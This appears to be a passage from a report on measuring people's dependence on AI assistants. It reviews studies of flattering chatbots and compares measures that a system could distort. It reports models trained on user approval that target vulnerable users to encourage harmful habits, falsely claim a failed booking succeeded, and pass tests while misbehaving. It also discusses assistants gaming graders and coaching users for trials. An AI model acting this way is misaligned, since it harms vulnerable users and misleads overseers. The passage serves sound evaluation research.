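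*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from people who talked to chatbots, in five studies with 3,075 participants. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared flattering AI with a neutral version that presented several perspectives without taking sides.

The first study found that people wanted understanding and encouragement more from friends and family than from AI. In the second, people who discussed a personal problem with the flattering AI felt that it gave them more understanding and encouragement than the neutral AI did, but no more useful information. In the third, people who had just talked to the flattering AI expected to need more effort (0.18 standard deviations) to make themselves understood by someone close to them. They also felt less need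 to discuss the problem further.

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which those with an AI had 12 conversations. By the end, people with the flattering version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than with the neutral version. People with the flattering version were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points versus 5.70). They spent as much time with other people, however, so a measure of dependence that counted hours with friends would not have detected this difference.

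The change in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted, so it may have occurred because people immediately liked the flattering AI, rather than because what they wanted gradually changed. The result for social satisfaction is also less certain, since the researchers planned that measure only as exploratory. Asking people again after several weeks without the AI would show whether either effect lasts.

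In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three AIs: a flattering one, a neutral one and one that challenged their views. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering AI. These people often said it had understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. So if people who had used both versions preferred A to B, that would be weak evidence that A was better for them.

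### Automated tests that grade replies

A company can also try to measure dependence without any users. It writes a few hundred test conversations, has the assistant reply to them, and has another language model grade the replies. The grader might look for replies in which the assistant says it is lonely, discourages the user from seeing friends, or gives a student the whole solution when she asked for a hint.

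These grades measure the assistant's behaviour, so they are only a proxy for what happens to its users. They are a good proxy if the graded behaviours cause dependence and the assistant behaves with real users as it does in the test. Checking either condition requires evidence from users.

Such tests are the easiest measure to train against, because a computer can produce a grade for every reply within seconds. Meta's training on hearts took about 10,000 steps, with 128 examples per step and four candidate replies for each example. That makes

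10,000 × 128 × 4 ≈ 5.1 million

replies to grade. An automated grader can do this, but nobody can survey people three months after each of five million replies. A developer can also run the same test on every new version and keep making changes until the grade is good.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how a system can pass general tests and still harm some people. They trained small language models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed their problems, and some approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise them from what they had written about themselves. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else sensible advice.

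Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change after this training, and they showed no change when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the test scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour. In another setting, the model learned to claim that it had made a booking when the booking system had failed. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the original model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of making the booking.

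The users in this study were language models, and the models it trained are much weaker than current ones. The study shows that such targeting can arise, but not how often. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 raised similar concerns about training a widely used product on users' ratings.

Targeting would also be hard to detect with a questionnaire. If version A raised the scores of 2% of its users by one point and affected nobody else, an experiment would need about 5,100 people on each version to detect the effect, assuming the same spread of scores as in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

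Automated tests are still useful before a trial because they can show whether versions A and B differ in the ways the researchers expect. A bad result is a good reason to fix a model before anyone uses it, but a good result is less informative, especially if the developer has trained the model on the same test.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Who records it | How the system could distort it | Can it enter training? | What protects it |
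|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires about AI use | Users | By reassuring them | Yes, if the developer gets the answers | Independent collection, secret questions |
| Ratings of wanting and liking | Users | By flattery or constant novelty | Easily, much like thumbs-up ratings | Independent collection, ratings outside the app |
| Usage logs | The company | By splitting sessions or moving use elsewhere | Easily, and developers already do this | Definitions fixed in advance, records from all devices |
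| Plans, limits and what people pay for them | Users and a separate app | By changing what people plan | Yes, but each answer takes effort to collect | Plans recorded before the trial, real payments |
| A break from AI | Researchers | By making people feel guilty about leaving | With difficulty, since each result takes weeks | Absence of the system, delay |
| Sleep, work and time with others | Users or devices | By influencing how people remember their week | Yes, if the developer has the data | Questions that don't mention AI, independent records |
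| Unaided tests | Researchers | By coaching people for the test | Yes, if the developer knows the tasks | Absence of the system, new tasks, delay |
| Automated grading of replies | Another model | By behaving differently in the test | Very easily, after every reply | Secret conversations, checks against user outcomes |

Independent collection means that someone other than the developer asks the questions and keeps the answers. This prevents the developer from training the assistant directly on those answers, but the assistant can still influence what people say. An independent researcher would have got the same misleading scores in the reassurance example.

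Study materials are hard to keep secret in a long trial. After one of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, a participant posted a screenshot of the chatbot's goodbye on Reddit, where other participants joined the discussion. People may also ask the assistant what a survey question means, and the developer may later train on that conversation. Researchers can reduce the damage from such leaks by giving each person a random selection from a large set of questions.

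The developer should also freeze both versions before the trial begins and keep the participants' conversations out of training until the trial ends. Researchers can then hide one measure from the developer. If the score the developer knows about improves by 0.08 points and the hidden one doesn't change, gaming is a likely explanation, provided that both measures are equally sensitive.

Testing people without the system protects best against distortion, because the system can't help or reassure them while they work. But its earlier behavior can still affect the results. If the developer of version B knew that the trial would test how well programmers find bugs, B might drill them on the kinds of bug most likely to appear. The table shows what could happen to the programmer and others like her.

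| Share of bugs found without AI | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds that version B had drilled | 50% | 80% |
| Other kinds | 50% | 50% |
| A test with 80% drilled kinds | 50% | 74% |
| A test with 20% drilled kinds | 50% | 56% |

On the first test, version B seems to improve people's unaided performance by 24 percentage points. If only a fifth of the bugs in their actual work are of the drilled kinds, as in the second test, the benefit is 6 points. The first test then overstates the benefit fourfold, though this distortion is milder than false reassurance because the programmers have learned something.

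Researchers can make coaching less effective by choosing the tasks after the developer has finished both versions and by drawing them from each person's own work. They should also include kinds of problem that people haven't practised and repeat the test some weeks later, when people may have forgotten drilled answers. To prepare people for all of that, a developer would have to teach them the skill.
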